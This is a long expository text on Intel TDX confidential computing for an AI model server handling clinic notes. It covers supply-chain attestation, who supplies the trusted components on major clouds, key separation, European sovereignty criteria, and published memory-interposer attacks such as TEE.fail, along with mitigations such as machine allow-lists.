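Suppose a developer adds a feature that saves failed requests to help engineers investigate errors. The saved requests contain patient notes, and the server uploads them to the AI company each night. The reviewer takes the feature for ordinary error handling and approves it. Every later check succeeds. The independent builder gets the same hash, the provenance is accurate, the log contains the release and the quote matches. Arko and Asad say that attested builds faithfully reproduce whatever is in the source.

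The chain still helps after someone discovers the problem, because its records identify the change, the releases that contain it and whoever signed them. The records can also force an attacker to make changes publicly. In 2024, an attacker hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program, by adding a file to the release package but not to the public repository. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that an attested build from the repository would have forced the attacker to put the file there, where reviewers could have seen it, though they might still have overlooked it.

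Dependencies are harder to review because the AI company's developers did not write them, and a model server uses many. A lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of each dependency, stops an attacker from secretly replacing one. It does not help if the developers update to a malicious version, as they could easily have done with TanStack's packages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries that the server needs. They also advise caution with build tools, citing a 2016 demonstration in which developers downloaded tools for SGX over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have altered them.

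A public log helps only if people read it. The secret release described earlier would have a valid receipt and could stay in the log unnoticed for years. Public logs can work at scale, as they do for web certificates. Those logs hold more than 10 billion certificates, and browser makers have removed certificate authorities that broke the rules. But far fewer people watch an AI company's inference server.

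The clinic could run a daily program that lists every new entry under the AI company's name and raises an alert if one has no published source code. Running the program takes little effort, but someone still has to investigate the alerts and rebuild the releases. Customers may not want to do that work. One developer, whose company treats reproducibility as a selling point, told Wilde and colleagues that customers think verification is very important until they learn what it involves, and then settle for a checkbox.

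## Who supplies the trusted parts: the operator or third parties

The AI company's signatures and logs cover its own releases. The operator usually supplies the firmware that starts the trust domain, and often offers to check the quotes and store the keys. In *SoK*, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) studied the confidential virtual machines of AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud and found that all three providers kept control of critical parts of the trusted software. A clinic that accepts those parts without checking them still relies on the operator.

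### The parts a deployment needs

Besides the processor and Intel's code, a TDX service needs several parts that can come from different suppliers. Some operators add a paravisor, a privileged layer inside the trust domain that runs beneath the customer's operating system and handles devices and live migration for it. A service made of containers also needs orchestration software, which decides which containers start and with what settings.

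A customer who uses the operator's version of a part has to trust the operator for that part. The last column of the table lists who the customer has to trust instead when using the independent version.

| Part | Operator's version | Independent version | Whom the customer trusts instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest firmware | Google's closed-source firmware | Open-source firmware, such as OVMF, that the AI company builds | The AI company and the code's reviewers |
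| Paravisor | Azure's paravisor | None, or the open-source COCONUT-SVSM | Nobody, or that project's developers and reviewers |
| Virtual TPM | One that runs beside the hypervisor | One inside the trust domain, or the RTMRs | The TPM software's developers, or Intel |
| Operating-system image | A ready-made cloud image | An image that the AI company builds | The AI company |
| Container orchestration | Azure's confidential container groups | Confidential Containers, Contrast or dstack | The software's developers and reviewers |
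| Quote verification | Microsoft Azure Attestation | Intel Trust Authority, or the clinic's own verifier | Intel, whose root key the clinic already accepts |
| Key management | The cloud's key service | A key service that runs elsewhere | Whoever runs it |

Most cloud customers also use the operator's databases, identity management or monitoring agents. ANSSI points out that once such a service processes the data, the trusted computing base effectively includes the operator's entire environment. It gives a similar warning about "confidential services", ready-made services that a provider says it runs in protected machines. The provider still controls these services, and users can never meaningfully attest them. If the AI company kept the clinic's summaries unencrypted in the operator's database, the operator could read them even if the firmware were independent.

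### The argument for independent suppliers

The case for getting these parts from someone other than the operator rests on three premises:

1. Attestation protects a customer against the operator only if the operator does not control how the server produces the evidence, how the verifier judges it, or what happens as a result.
2. An operator that supplies the guest firmware, the verifier or the key service regains some of that control.
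3. An independent supplier is less likely than the operator to use that control against the customer.

If all three are true, customers who replace the operator's parts with independent ones rely less on the operator.

Premise 1 is true only if "control" has a narrow meaning. AWS wrote the firmware for its AMD machines, but it publishes the source code, and customers can rebuild it and reproduce the measurement. AWS could still add a backdoor, but either it would be in the published source, where customers can look for it, or the measurement would no longer match that source. The danger is in parts that the operator controls and nobody else can check. Closed-source firmware from an independent company would also be impossible for others to check. According to Thijsman and colleagues, a verifier who does not want to trust the operator blindly has to check each link in the chain separately.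 This requires open formats and preferably open-source code.

An operator's own evidence can also be useful. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a TDX quote with evidence from a TPM that the infrastructure owner certifies, which would show that the server belongs to a known cloud provider. The paper argues that such a provider would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own hardware. The proposal makes sense for a customer who fears an unknown host more than Google. It is compatible with premise 1 because the operator's statement supplements Intel's evidence. If the operator's part fails, the customer still has the ordinary TDX guarantee.

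### How firmware gives control back

The operator's firmware can misreport which kernel it starts, even though the TDX module measures the firmware. Suppose the operator writes firmware that starts the operator's own kernel but records *k*, the digest of the kernel that the AI company approved. The TDX module hashes this firmware correctly and gets *F*, which the operator has published as the reference value for its firmware.

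MRTD then matches *F*, the RTMR that records the kernel has the expected value, and the event log replays correctly. An independent verifier would accept the quote, and an independent key service would release the key to the weights. The operator's kernel could then read that key. Using an independent verifier and key service does not solve this problem, because both depend on what the firmware recorded.

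Publishing the hash of closed-source firmware still gives the clinic good protection against a rogue employee. An employee who secretly changed the firmware on one server would also change MRTD, and the clinic would reject the quote. The hash gives much less protection against the company itself, or against a government that can compel the company. To attack the clinic this way, the company would have to put the altered firmware on all its servers, or publish an extra reference value and hope that nobody questioned it.

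Verifiers and key services give the operator more direct control. An operator that runs the verifier can approve a bad quote, and one that holds the key to the weights can decrypt them without starting a trust domain. Premise 2 is therefore true of all three parts. However, the clinic and the AI company can replace the verifier and the key service without the operator's permission, while they usually cannot replace the firmware.

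### What customers can change on each cloud

Sardar (2025), in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, checked the large clouds for three things: firmware that is open source and independently reproducible, a virtual TPM that runs inside the confidential virtual machine, and a way for the customer to fetch the raw evidence directly. No provider had all three. The table combines these results with those of Eisoldt and colleagues.

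| What the customer can do | AWS (AMD) | Azure (AMD) | Google Cloud (TDX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the firmware | No | No | No |
| Rebuild the firmware from source | Yes | No | No |
| Choose the operating-system image | Yes, but AWS modifies it | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch the hardware's evidence directly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Use a virtual TPM inside the protected machine | No | Yes | No |
| Check the operating system | No | Only by trusting Microsoft's paravisor | Only by trusting Google's firmware |
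| Use another verifier | Yes | Yes, with a report from startup | Yes |

These results date from 2025. Only the Google column covers TDX, but the other two show which parts an operator can choose to open.

On Google Cloud, customers can bring their own operating-system image, get quotes directly from the hardware and check them with open-source tools. The firmware's source is closed, so they can compare its measurement only with a value from Google. The firmware also makes the first entries in the RTMRs. Eisoldt and colleagues therefore list both Intel and Google as trusted parties.

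Even so, of the five products in the study, only Google's TDX machines had startup measurements that identified the customer's particular system. This is in large part because TDX's RTMRs record the operating system as it loads, while AMD's SEV-SNP has no equivalent registers. Customers on AMD machines usually need a virtual TPM for this, so it matters who controls the TPM.

**Azure.** The customer's operating system on Azure's AMD machines could not request evidence from the processor. Microsoft's paravisor requested one report at startup and stored it in the virtual TPM. The clinic could read that report but could not add a nonce to it. For recent measurements, it would have to accept statements signed with the virtual TPM's own key. The hardware report contained a hash covering this key, but the key's certificate came from Microsoft. Eisoldt and colleagues managed to check the certificate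 against a key in an Azure FAQ but found the authority behind it poorly documented. Sardar also asks who signs the virtual TPM's endorsement key, which identifies the TPM to outsiders.

Customers of Azure's container service had to trust Microsoft to enforce their policies, because the program that enforced them was Microsoft's and closed-source. A customer could write a policy listing the permitted containers and commands, and the hardware report contained the policy's hash. The customer could therefore verify which policy the program had received, but not whether the program followed it.

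Azure's TDX machines were still in preview during the study. They are now on general sale and use TDX partitioning, which allows a paravisor to run inside the trust domain. Microsoft has also developed OpenHCL, an open-source paravisor; according to Rezabek and colleagues, the paravisor was closed-source before that. OpenHCL is an improvement if customers can rebuild the version running on their server and get the measurement in its quote. Customers still cannot detect errors by comparing the paravisor's measurements with those of their own system, because the two cover different components.

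AWS open-sourced its firmware, but customers have no final operating-system image to hash, because a closed-source AWS tool modifies their image before launch and they cannot export the result. AWS's virtual TPM could measure the operating system, but it runs outside the protected machine, where the hypervisor manages it.

The products still make an attack by a single employee much harder, so Eisoldt and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that, strictly speaking, these gaps make them superfluous. ANSSI also found it "impossible" to attest the whole boot chain on cloud offerings as of October 2025, but still advises customers to switch the protection on. It adds that customers can already close the gaps on bare-metal servers, where they rent the whole machine and install their own host software, though this takes expert engineering.

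ANSSI asks providers to offer open-source firmware, measurements of every layer up to the applications, and either customisation or reproducible builds for each component. Customers who remove the operator's software may lose conveniences such as the remote console or the agent that configures a new machine when it first starts.

### Independent verification

Intel Trust Authority is an online service that checks quotes from Azure, Google Cloud and privately owned servers. Azure and Google implement TDX differently, so Intel provides an adapter for each and a single interface for customers. The service can also check an NVIDIA H100 together with the trust domain. Its TD Integrity feature covers more of the software by checking the boot logs and the TPM as well as the quote.

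An AI company that used Trust Authority could move between clouds without relying on each operator to verify its own machines. But according to Intel's documentation, some of the reference values for TD Integrity come from the cloud providers. If Google supplies both the firmware and its expected hash, Intel can independently confirm that the two match, but the match does not show that the firmware is trustworthy.

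Cohere, an AI company, uses Trust Authority for its Model Vault Encrypted service. Cohere's *Security Model* lists both the cloud provider and Cohere itself as untrusted. On the same page, Cohere acknowledges that some platform firmware and virtual-device components from the hardware vendor and the cloud provider are closed source, and it treats them as part of the hardware vendor's root of trust. That classification is questionable for any component the cloud provider wrote, because a chip maker's signature on a measurement does not show that the measured code is trustworthy. Customers who use these components therefore still trust the cloud provider to some extent.

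Microsoft's own verifier, Microsoft Azure Attestation, runs in an SGX enclave, so Microsoft's staff cannot alter it at will. Its certificate contains a quote that lets customers check the enclave's measurement. Since the source is closed, they can compare the measurement only with a value from Microsoft. Eisoldt and colleagues therefore still count Microsoft as a trusted party for customers who use the service.

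The clinic can avoid this problem by running a verifier itself. If it lacks the staff for this, it could use Trust Authority but keep the raw quotes and recheck a sample on its own computer. If Trust Authority approved a bad quote, the clinic might then have proof of the error. Cohere mentions another option, an Intel service called Faithful Verification that lets customers check the attestation service itself.

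### Open-source stacks

Several open-source projects combine orchestration, verification and key release, so that customers need fewer of the operator's services. They differ mainly in where the verifier runs and where the keys are stored.

Confidential Containers runs each group of Kubernetes containers in its own confidential virtual machine. Its companion software, Trustee, includes a verifier and a key service. The AI company can run Trustee in its own office, where the operator has no access to it.

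Edgeless Systems' Contrast uses a coordinator that runs in a confidential virtual machine alongside the customer's other machines. The AI company attests the coordinator and gives it a manifest of the permitted containers and their settings. The coordinator then checks the other machines against the manifest, so the clinic can attest one coordinator instead of every machine in a large service.

dstack, the software behind Phala's cloud service, provides a small operating-system image and a way to run ordinary containers in a trust domain. Its key service also runs in a trust domain, so the company that hosts the key service should not be able to read the keys.

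A TDX flaw that exposed the model server would probably also expose a key service or coordinator on the operator's servers, and with it the keys for many servers. Running Trustee on the AI company's own premises avoids this risk. The operator could also switch off both the model server and a key service that it hosts. However, hosting the key service with the operator means the AI company does not need a second data centre or a network link to one.

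None of these systems can replace the guest firmware on a cloud that does not allow it, so an AI company that wants to choose every layer has to find an operator that permits this. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which the operator supplies almost nothing except the hardware and the host software.

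Manifold Labs, which runs this service, rents out computing power from anonymous owners of TDX servers with NVIDIA GPUs. It works as follows:

1. Manifold copies a standard Ubuntu image, encrypts it with a new key and adds its own attestation program.
2. It calculates the measurement that the finished machine should produce and stores this with the key.
3. The server's owner downloads the encrypted image, the firmware and a launch script from Manifold.
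4. When the machine starts, the attestation program sends a quote to Manifold's key service, which has Intel Trust Authority check it.
5. The key service compares the measurements with the stored values and releases the disk key if they match.
6. The machine attests again about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce and a report from the GPUs.

The server's owner could replace the firmware, but the measurements would change and the disk would stay locked. This avoids the main weakness of the large clouds, because the owner does not decide which firmware counts as genuine.

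Manifold decides instead. It supplies the image, the firmware and the expected measurements, and it runs the key service. Separate validators on the network forward the later quotes, which is meant to prevent any single party from manipulating the results. But the validators have no access to Trust Authority, so they send every quote to Manifold's key service. A dishonest or hacked Manifold could approve a bad machine without the validators' help. The paper has co-authors from Manifold and Intel, who have an interest in the design, though they acknowledge that decentralisation redistributes the trust problem without eliminating it.

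### Keeping keys away from the operator

The key service is the operator-supplied part that customers have most reason to replace. ANSSI says that customers must explicitly trust a cloud provider that also releases their secrets. Bringing your own key, an option on many clouds, does not help because the customer still relies on the provider to use the key as intended. ANSSI suggests using a key service run by a separate company or by the customer.

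With a separate key service, neither the operator nor the service can read the model alone. The AI company could go further and split the key between two services:

*K* = *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂

Here *K*₁ is a random string and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Neither share alone reveals anything about *K*, so the trust domain has to satisfy both services before it can decrypt the weights, and an attacker who took over only one service could not decrypt them.

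Each additional service adds a point of failure. ANSSI warns that a fault in the cloud, the outside key service or the connection between them could stop the whole system. If the cloud and the key service are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are available about 99.8% of the time, and expected downtime rises from about 9 to about 17.5 hours a year.

The AI company's loss would be smaller than this, because a trust domain keeps the key in memory after starting. If the key service failed for an hour, running servers would continue to summarise notes, but the company could not start new ones. The company could reduce the remaining risk by running a second copy of the service in another location, but it would then have to protect both.

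Ideally, a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys) would hold the key and check quotes itself. ANSSI found no such product in October 2025, so a key service usually has to check the quote in ordinary software or in its own trusted execution environment.

### Whether the trust only moves

Premise 3 is the most disputed. Critics say that independent suppliers give customers new companies to trust without making them safer. The *Technology brief* from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre makes a similar point about the technology as a whole, which is that excluding the operator means trusting the hardware supplier.

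Moving trust can still reduce risk if an attacker then needs two parties instead of one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the operator would try to steal the weights and a 2% chance that the key service's owner would help. If the operator holds the key, the risk of theft is 1%. If the two companies act independently, it is

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

or one in 5,000. The figures are invented, but they show why companies commonly require two people to approve a large payment.

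The calculation changes for a supplier that could leak the notes without help. A company that provides the model server's container image has code inside the trust domain that can read every prompt. If the clinic's service uses images from five companies, any one of them could leak the notes, so the risks add up instead of multiplying. The AI company should therefore split a power, such as releasing a key, among separate suppliers, but run code from as few suppliers as possible inside the domain.

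**Intel as chip maker and verifier.** A customer of Trust Authority asks Intel to judge evidence from Intel's own processors, using Intel's rules on which versions are current. This conflict of interest is less serious because every verifier relies on Intel's root key, so the clinic has to trust Intel anyway. Trust Authority adds a smaller risk that Intel's staff or an attacker could make the online service approve a bad quote without using the root key. The clinic can avoid this added risk by running its own verifier, but it would still depend on Intel's hardware and certificates.

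A third-party verifier may rent its servers from the operator it is supposed to check. If it runs in ordinary virtual machines, the operator could take its signing key and use it to approve any quote. Running the verifier in a trust domain is much safer, but the verifier then depends on the technology it is checking. The clinic should ask any verification service where it runs and who can change its software.

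One government may have power over both the operator and the key service. If it can order both to cooperate, the probabilities in the calculation are no longer independent, and the risk could return to nearly 1%. A key service in another country would make such an order harder to enforce, though that country's government might have similar powers.

A small supplier's code may have had no outside review, whereas Google and Microsoft have paid for months of expert review of the TDX module. The flaws in Cocos AI and Contrast show that specialist companies make serious mistakes too. ANSSI says customers currently face an unattractive choice between building an error-prone system themselves and relying on opaque third-party infrastructure that they cannot meaningfully attest.

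Small suppliers can also go out of business. Thijsman and colleagues give the example of Enarx, an open-source framework for running applications in trusted execution environments. Its parent company, Profian, shut down in 2023. The code remained available, but the companion services went offline, and the researchers now consider Enarx impractical to deploy.

Open code reduces these risks only if customers can rebuild it, run every service themselves and find someone to fix its faults. If an AI company can rebuild the operator's component and check its measurement, it should prefer a well-reviewed component from the operator to an obscure one that nobody has examined. The choice is easier for verifiers and key services, because the AI company can run any of several maintained projects without giving the supplier access to its keys.

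Premise 3 therefore holds for suppliers that customers can check, or that share a power with someone else. It fails for a closed-source supplier that takes over the operator's position, unless the customer has a separate reason to trust that company more. Customers may even prefer the operator in some collaborations. Eisoldt and colleagues note that companies pooling data for drug development may worry mostly about each other and regard the cloud provider as neutral.

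### Claims of sovereignty

The choice of supplier also matters in the European debate about digital sovereignty, or how much control customers and governments keep over services that depend on foreign companies. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can require a provider to disclose data on its servers, even if they are abroad. If a trust domain hides the clinic's notes from an American operator, the operator has nothing readable to disclose. The protection is weaker if the operator also supplies closed-source firmware or holds the keys, because it might be able to read the notes.

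Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published C3A, a set of criteria for judging such claims, on 27 April 2026. Cloud customers can use the criteria to assess how much control they retain over a service. arc42's *C3A*, a summary by a German software architecture group, quotes the BSI describing C3A as "a guiding framework" that "is not binding in itself". Customers choose the criteria that fit their own risks, and providers can have an auditor confirm that they meet them.

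C3A covers six areas: strategy, law and jurisdiction, data, operations, the supply chain and technology. It assumes that the provider already meets C5, the BSI's catalogue of cloud security requirements. The heise online article *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* explains that a technically secure service does not necessarily meet the sovereignty requirements. Under this approach, a valid TDX quote would not make a service sovereign.

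Two of the criteria bear directly on the clinic's service:

- **External keys.** Infrastructure and platform services need external management of encryption keys or an equivalent mechanism. An additional criterion extends this to finished software services.
- **Disconnection.** The service has to keep running when the provider cuts its network connections outside the EU, and the provider has to test this every year. Customers' own connections are exempt.

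The first criterion supports moving keys away from the operator. The second could cause trouble for an AI company that checks quotes with a service outside the EU, because new attestations would fail as soon as the connection closed. A verifier inside the EU with cached collateral could keep checking quotes for up to 30 days before Intel's data expired. After that, it would have to accept expired data or refuse new connections.

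CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, considers C3A too lenient. According to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*, it argues that the criteria legitimise the continued use of large American cloud companies as subcontractors and so leave customers exposed to foreign law and supplier lock-in. CISPE's members compete with those companies and would gain from stricter rules. The objection is still relevant to confidential computing, because a European company that resells an American cloud may have no control over the guest firmware.

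France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says that confidential computing is not sufficient on its own to meet section 19.6 (protection against non-European law) of SecNumCloud, the French security standard for cloud providers. In a joint statement, ANSSI and its German counterpart, BSI (2025), also warn that reliance on non-European technology creates "significant liabilities" for security, resilience and sovereignty.

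Sardar (2026) argues in *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* that Europe cannot claim sovereignty through confidential computing while it has to trust chip makers elsewhere. Switching from Intel to AMD would not help, because both are American. European firmware, verifiers and key services would reduce a clinic's reliance on an American operator, but the clinic would still depend on an American company for the root key and the processor.

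German data protection authorities have also criticised how suppliers advertise the technology. *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), a resolution by their joint conference, the DSK, notes that some suppliers use the term for memory encryption and others for mere limits on access to reserved memory. The DSK rejects the general claim that such products keep data secret even from the cloud operator.

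Parts of the German health system already require stronger protection from the infrastructure provider than the large clouds fully offer. gematik, which sets technical rules for digital health services in Germany, requires trusted execution environments for electronic patient records, among other uses. It also requires "provider exclusion", meaning that technical measures must prevent infrastructure providers from reaching the cryptographic keys or profiling users. Eisoldt and colleagues found that none of the five cloud products they examined removed the need to trust the provider. To comply fully, a company would probably have to rent dedicated servers and install its own firmware, or find an operator that lets customers rebuild every layer.

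## When the operator has physical access to the machine

Even if the AI company replaces all of the operator's software, the server stays in the operator's building, where a technician can open the case. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat TDX with cheap equipment. Intel and AMD replied that their products had never covered such attacks.

### How encryption can reveal repeated data

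TDX encrypts memory with a method called AES-XTS. The ciphertext, which is the encrypted form of the data, depends on three things:

ciphertext = *E*(*K*, address, data)

*K* is the trust domain's key. Because the formula includes the address, the same data encrypts to different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

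Suppose one memory location holds 1 if a patient's test was positive and 0 if it was negative, and the program reuses the location for four patients. The ciphertexts in this table are invented. The last column shows what would happen if the processor also mixed in a counter that changes with every write.

| Patient | Value | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
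| 1 | 0 | 8C | 51 |
| 2 | 0 | 8C | E7 |
| 3 | 1 | 3F | 0A |
| 4 | 0 | 8C | B4 |

An observer who sees only the third column can tell that patients 1, 2 and 4 had the same result. If the observer also knows that patient 1 tested negative, they can work out all four results without breaking the cipher or learning *K*. The fourth column reveals nothing about the results, because identical results have different ciphertexts.

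Real memory blocks are much longer, so this works only where the data has few plausible values. The free text of a patient note is hard to guess this way. Cryptographic keys are more exposed because software often processes them in small pieces, and they are also more useful to an attacker.

The owner bit keeps the hypervisor from reading the ciphertexts, but they also travel along the wires between the processor and the memory modules. An interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot, can record them there.

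Intel's older SGX design for consumer processors varied the encryption with every write, according to *TEE Anchor*. Intel gave this up on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated the first interposer attack on DDR5, the type of memory in current TDX servers. They disclosed the attack in October 2025 and published the full paper at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. Intel's security notice, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), adds fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors to the list of affected products.

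Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The TEE.fail team spent less than $1,000, buying parts second-hand.

The researchers recovered the provisioning certification key, which Intel certifies for each server, from Intel machines with the status UpToDate. They used it to approve their own attestation keys, which no Intel enclave had generated, and could then sign quotes with any contents. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one forged TDX quote passed verification as UpToDate despite its nonsensical measurements, and that the attack takes about 15 minutes. The essay is by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses trusted execution environments.

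The researchers then attacked several systems that rely on this evidence:

- **dstack.** Forged quotes broke the guarantees of every application built on it. The team also presented an NVIDIA GPU report from a different computer as its own. A notebook tool and a chat interface for a language model then passed both the TDX and the GPU checks while running with no protection at all.
- **BuilderNet.** This service assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without being noticed.
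- **Secret Network.** The team took a private key directly from the application's SGX enclave, and with it obtained the master key that protects the whole network's data.
- **AMD SEV-SNP.** The newest version hides ciphertexts from the hypervisor. The team read them from the wires instead and recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library.

The GPU result also defeats composite attestation, which relies on measured software in the trust domain to check that the GPU is the right one. A forged quote can contain the measurements of software that never ran, and in that case the GPU was never checked.

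The Secret Network result means that better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would not be enough, since an attacker can target an application's own keys directly. Moving quote signing out of SGX, as Intel's engineers have proposed, would leave those keys just as exposed. The timing of the OpenSSL code already did not depend on the key, but that does not prevent the attack, because the ciphertexts still repeat.

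### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two related attacks, both on older DDR4 memory, became public a few weeks before TEE.fail. In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted SGX keys from memory traffic (Underhill, 2025). Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the traffic as well as observing it. Its interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or restore old contents (The Hacker News, 2025).

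| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Systems attacked | Main result | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Intel SGX | Stolen attestation keys and forged SGX quotes | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects traffic | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Stolen attestation keys, forged TDX quotes and keys from AMD virtual machines | Under $1,000 |

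Of the three attacks, only TEE.fail works against TDX. In SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the TEE.fail researchers call the difference between the memory types "critical" for this reason.

### What one stolen key can do

An attacker who buys a single TDX server and extracts its key could use that key to sign a quote for an ordinary, unprotected computer. The quote would describe the computer as a trust domain running the AI company's approved release with debug off. It would pass all eight of the clinic's checks, because the certificates and the status are genuine and the attacker can fill in the expected measurements and report data.

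The stolen key does not decrypt the memory of any other server, so notes inside a genuine trust domain in a guarded building are still safe. But the attacker can use the key to forge quotes and collect new secrets from people who trust them. The attacker's server is at home, so Intel may never learn of the theft or revoke the certificate.

The weights are at greater risk than the notes. The clinic can make its notes hard to divert by also checking the AI company's ordinary web certificate, but the company's key service may release the decryption key to any machine that presents an acceptable quote. The operator, which already stores the encrypted weights, could forge a quote using a key from another server, receive the decryption key and decrypt the weights without touching the machine that the AI company rents.

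### The manufacturers' position

Intel (2025) says that AES-XTS offers limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". It had published these limits in 2021, so it treats WireTap and Battering RAM as out of scope and issued no CVE. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD likewise considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP and plans no mitigations (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

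The manufacturers are consistent, but their position does not fit well with how the industry describes the technology. KU Leuven notes that these products are meant to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself". The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition also puts in scope attacks that monitor the connection between processor and memory, as TEE.fail does.

The operator always has physical access, because it owns the building. TDX therefore protects customers from the operator's hypervisor and remote administrators, and from criminals who break into the operator's systems. But customers must still trust the operator as a company, and any technician who can spend a few undisturbed minutes at the right server.

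The importance of this risk depends on how likely such an attack is. The Ritual employee's essay argues that tampering with hardware in a large data centre is conspicuous, because someone has to bring in the equipment, get past the guards, install it on a live server and retrieve the results. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google and thinks its real purpose is to make it too expensive for anyone to force a provider to hand over customer data. Glaze considers removing the host from the trust boundary the wrong goal. On this view, a provider would not order its staff to steal from customers, since one whistleblower could ruin its business.

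KU Leuven is less reassuring, warning that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry out Battering RAM without leaving any trace. Both accounts can be right, because an attack may leave nothing in the machine's records and still be witnessed by people in the building. Glaze's argument is good for attacks that need many people at a large company, but much weaker for those by one dishonest technician or a government that can order the company to stay silent.

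### Proving where a machine is

A quote identifies the software and the processor's version, but not where the machine is located. The AI company knows which operator it rents from, but the clinic has to rely on the AI company to tell it. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses the term Proof of Cloud for cryptographic evidence that a protected workload runs on hardware in a known provider's facility. There are several ways to supply this evidence.

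**Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA).** This is the design from Rezabek and colleagues that adds a statement from a provider-certified TPM to the TDX quote:

1. The trust domain puts a hash of the TPM's public key in its own attestation report.
2. The verifier sends fresh nonces and receives both the TDX quote and the TPM's statement.
3. It checks that the key matches the hash and that the two sets of boot measurements agree.

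DCEA is designed to catch an operator who runs the trust domain on a machine in a basement and forwards the TPM requests to a real cloud server. The basement machine's report would not match the one from the cloud server's TPM. If the customer rents a whole physical server, DCEA can also measure the host software. In an ordinary cloud virtual machine, the provider runs the TPM itself, so the evidence is reliable only if the provider is honest.

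The security argument relies on the attacker being unable to forge hardware signatures, which TEE.fail makes doubtful. Someone with a key from another server could write the expected hash and measurements into a forged quote, and might get the matching TPM statement from a rented cloud machine. To rule this out, the verifier should also check which processor the quote came from.

**Allow-lists of known machines.** Intel's certificate for each server contains an identifier, the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID). Google now publishes a registry of the PPIDs of its TDX hosts, where a verifier can look up the PPID from the certificate that comes with the quote. Flashbots has added this check to its verification software, and Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to check the origin of the host and the virtual machine.

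This works even if the attacker has stolen a key. The attacker can put anything in a forged quote but cannot alter the certificate, because Intel signed it. The certificate contains the identifier of the server the key came from, and a server in the attacker's home is not in Google's registry.

Many blockchain projects have adopted some form of allow-list. According to the Ritual employee's essay, every network that published a response to these attacks either already restricted who could join or started to do so. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared registry of machines. Its members visit machines to confirm their locations, and a majority must approve each addition, which is thorough but slow.

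**Signed endorsements.** An operator can also sign a certificate for each of its machines, so the verifier doesn't have to consult a registry. Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). In Intel's draft specification, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), the owner or cloud provider, not Intel, signs the endorsement. The verifier accepts the endorsement if its machine identifier matches the one in the attestation evidence.

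TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, does much the same with ordinary certificates and works with AMD and Arm processors as well as Intel's. Any organisation can issue the certificates, including a hospital that owns its servers. In tests on Google Cloud, the extra check added about 5 milliseconds to verifying a TDX quote. The DCEA paper reports 300 to 550 milliseconds just to obtain the TPM's statement.

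Endorsements can go out of date. If an operator sells a server and forgets to revoke its certificate, the buyer gets a machine that still appears to be in the operator's data centre. POE reduces this risk by using an identifier that changes when the owner resets the machine, but a thief or a dishonest employee would skip the reset. Intel's tool for creating endorsements makes them valid for five years by default. The draft recommends shorter periods, and operators that want their endorsements to be reliable should use them.

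All of these methods reintroduce some trust in the operator. DCEA assumes that the provider protects its hardware, TEE Anchor treats an organisation's failure to guard its own machines as out of scope, and an allow-list is useless if someone can tamper with the machines on it. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, a longer version of the paper, acknowledges this and describes the aim as formalising trust that already exists. Such a check is still useful because it lets the clinic trust a company that it can name, question and sue, rather than whoever possesses the server.

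### Changing the memory encryption

Encryption that varies with every write would remove the weakness behind all three attacks without requiring more trust in the operator. But the processor would have to store a counter for each block of memory, protect the counters against tampering and read them along with the data. This would use memory and time, and AI workloads need a lot of both. Chuang and colleagues say more research is needed on how to encrypt large memories this way.

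Existing servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use, because Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine. TEE Anchor describes waiting for new hardware as unrealistic as of 2026.

The checksum mode in recent Xeon processors gives only partial protection against physical attacks. Intel recommends it as a defense against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. It does not help against TEE.fail, whose interposer only reads memory traffic, or against a device that replays old memory contents, a possible attack that Fortanix has reported to Intel.

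A more distant possibility is a chip that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in its own silicon, so that probing the chip tends to destroy the key. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open hardware of this kind. Developing its signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and securing the key inside a chip would not protect patient notes in ordinary memory.

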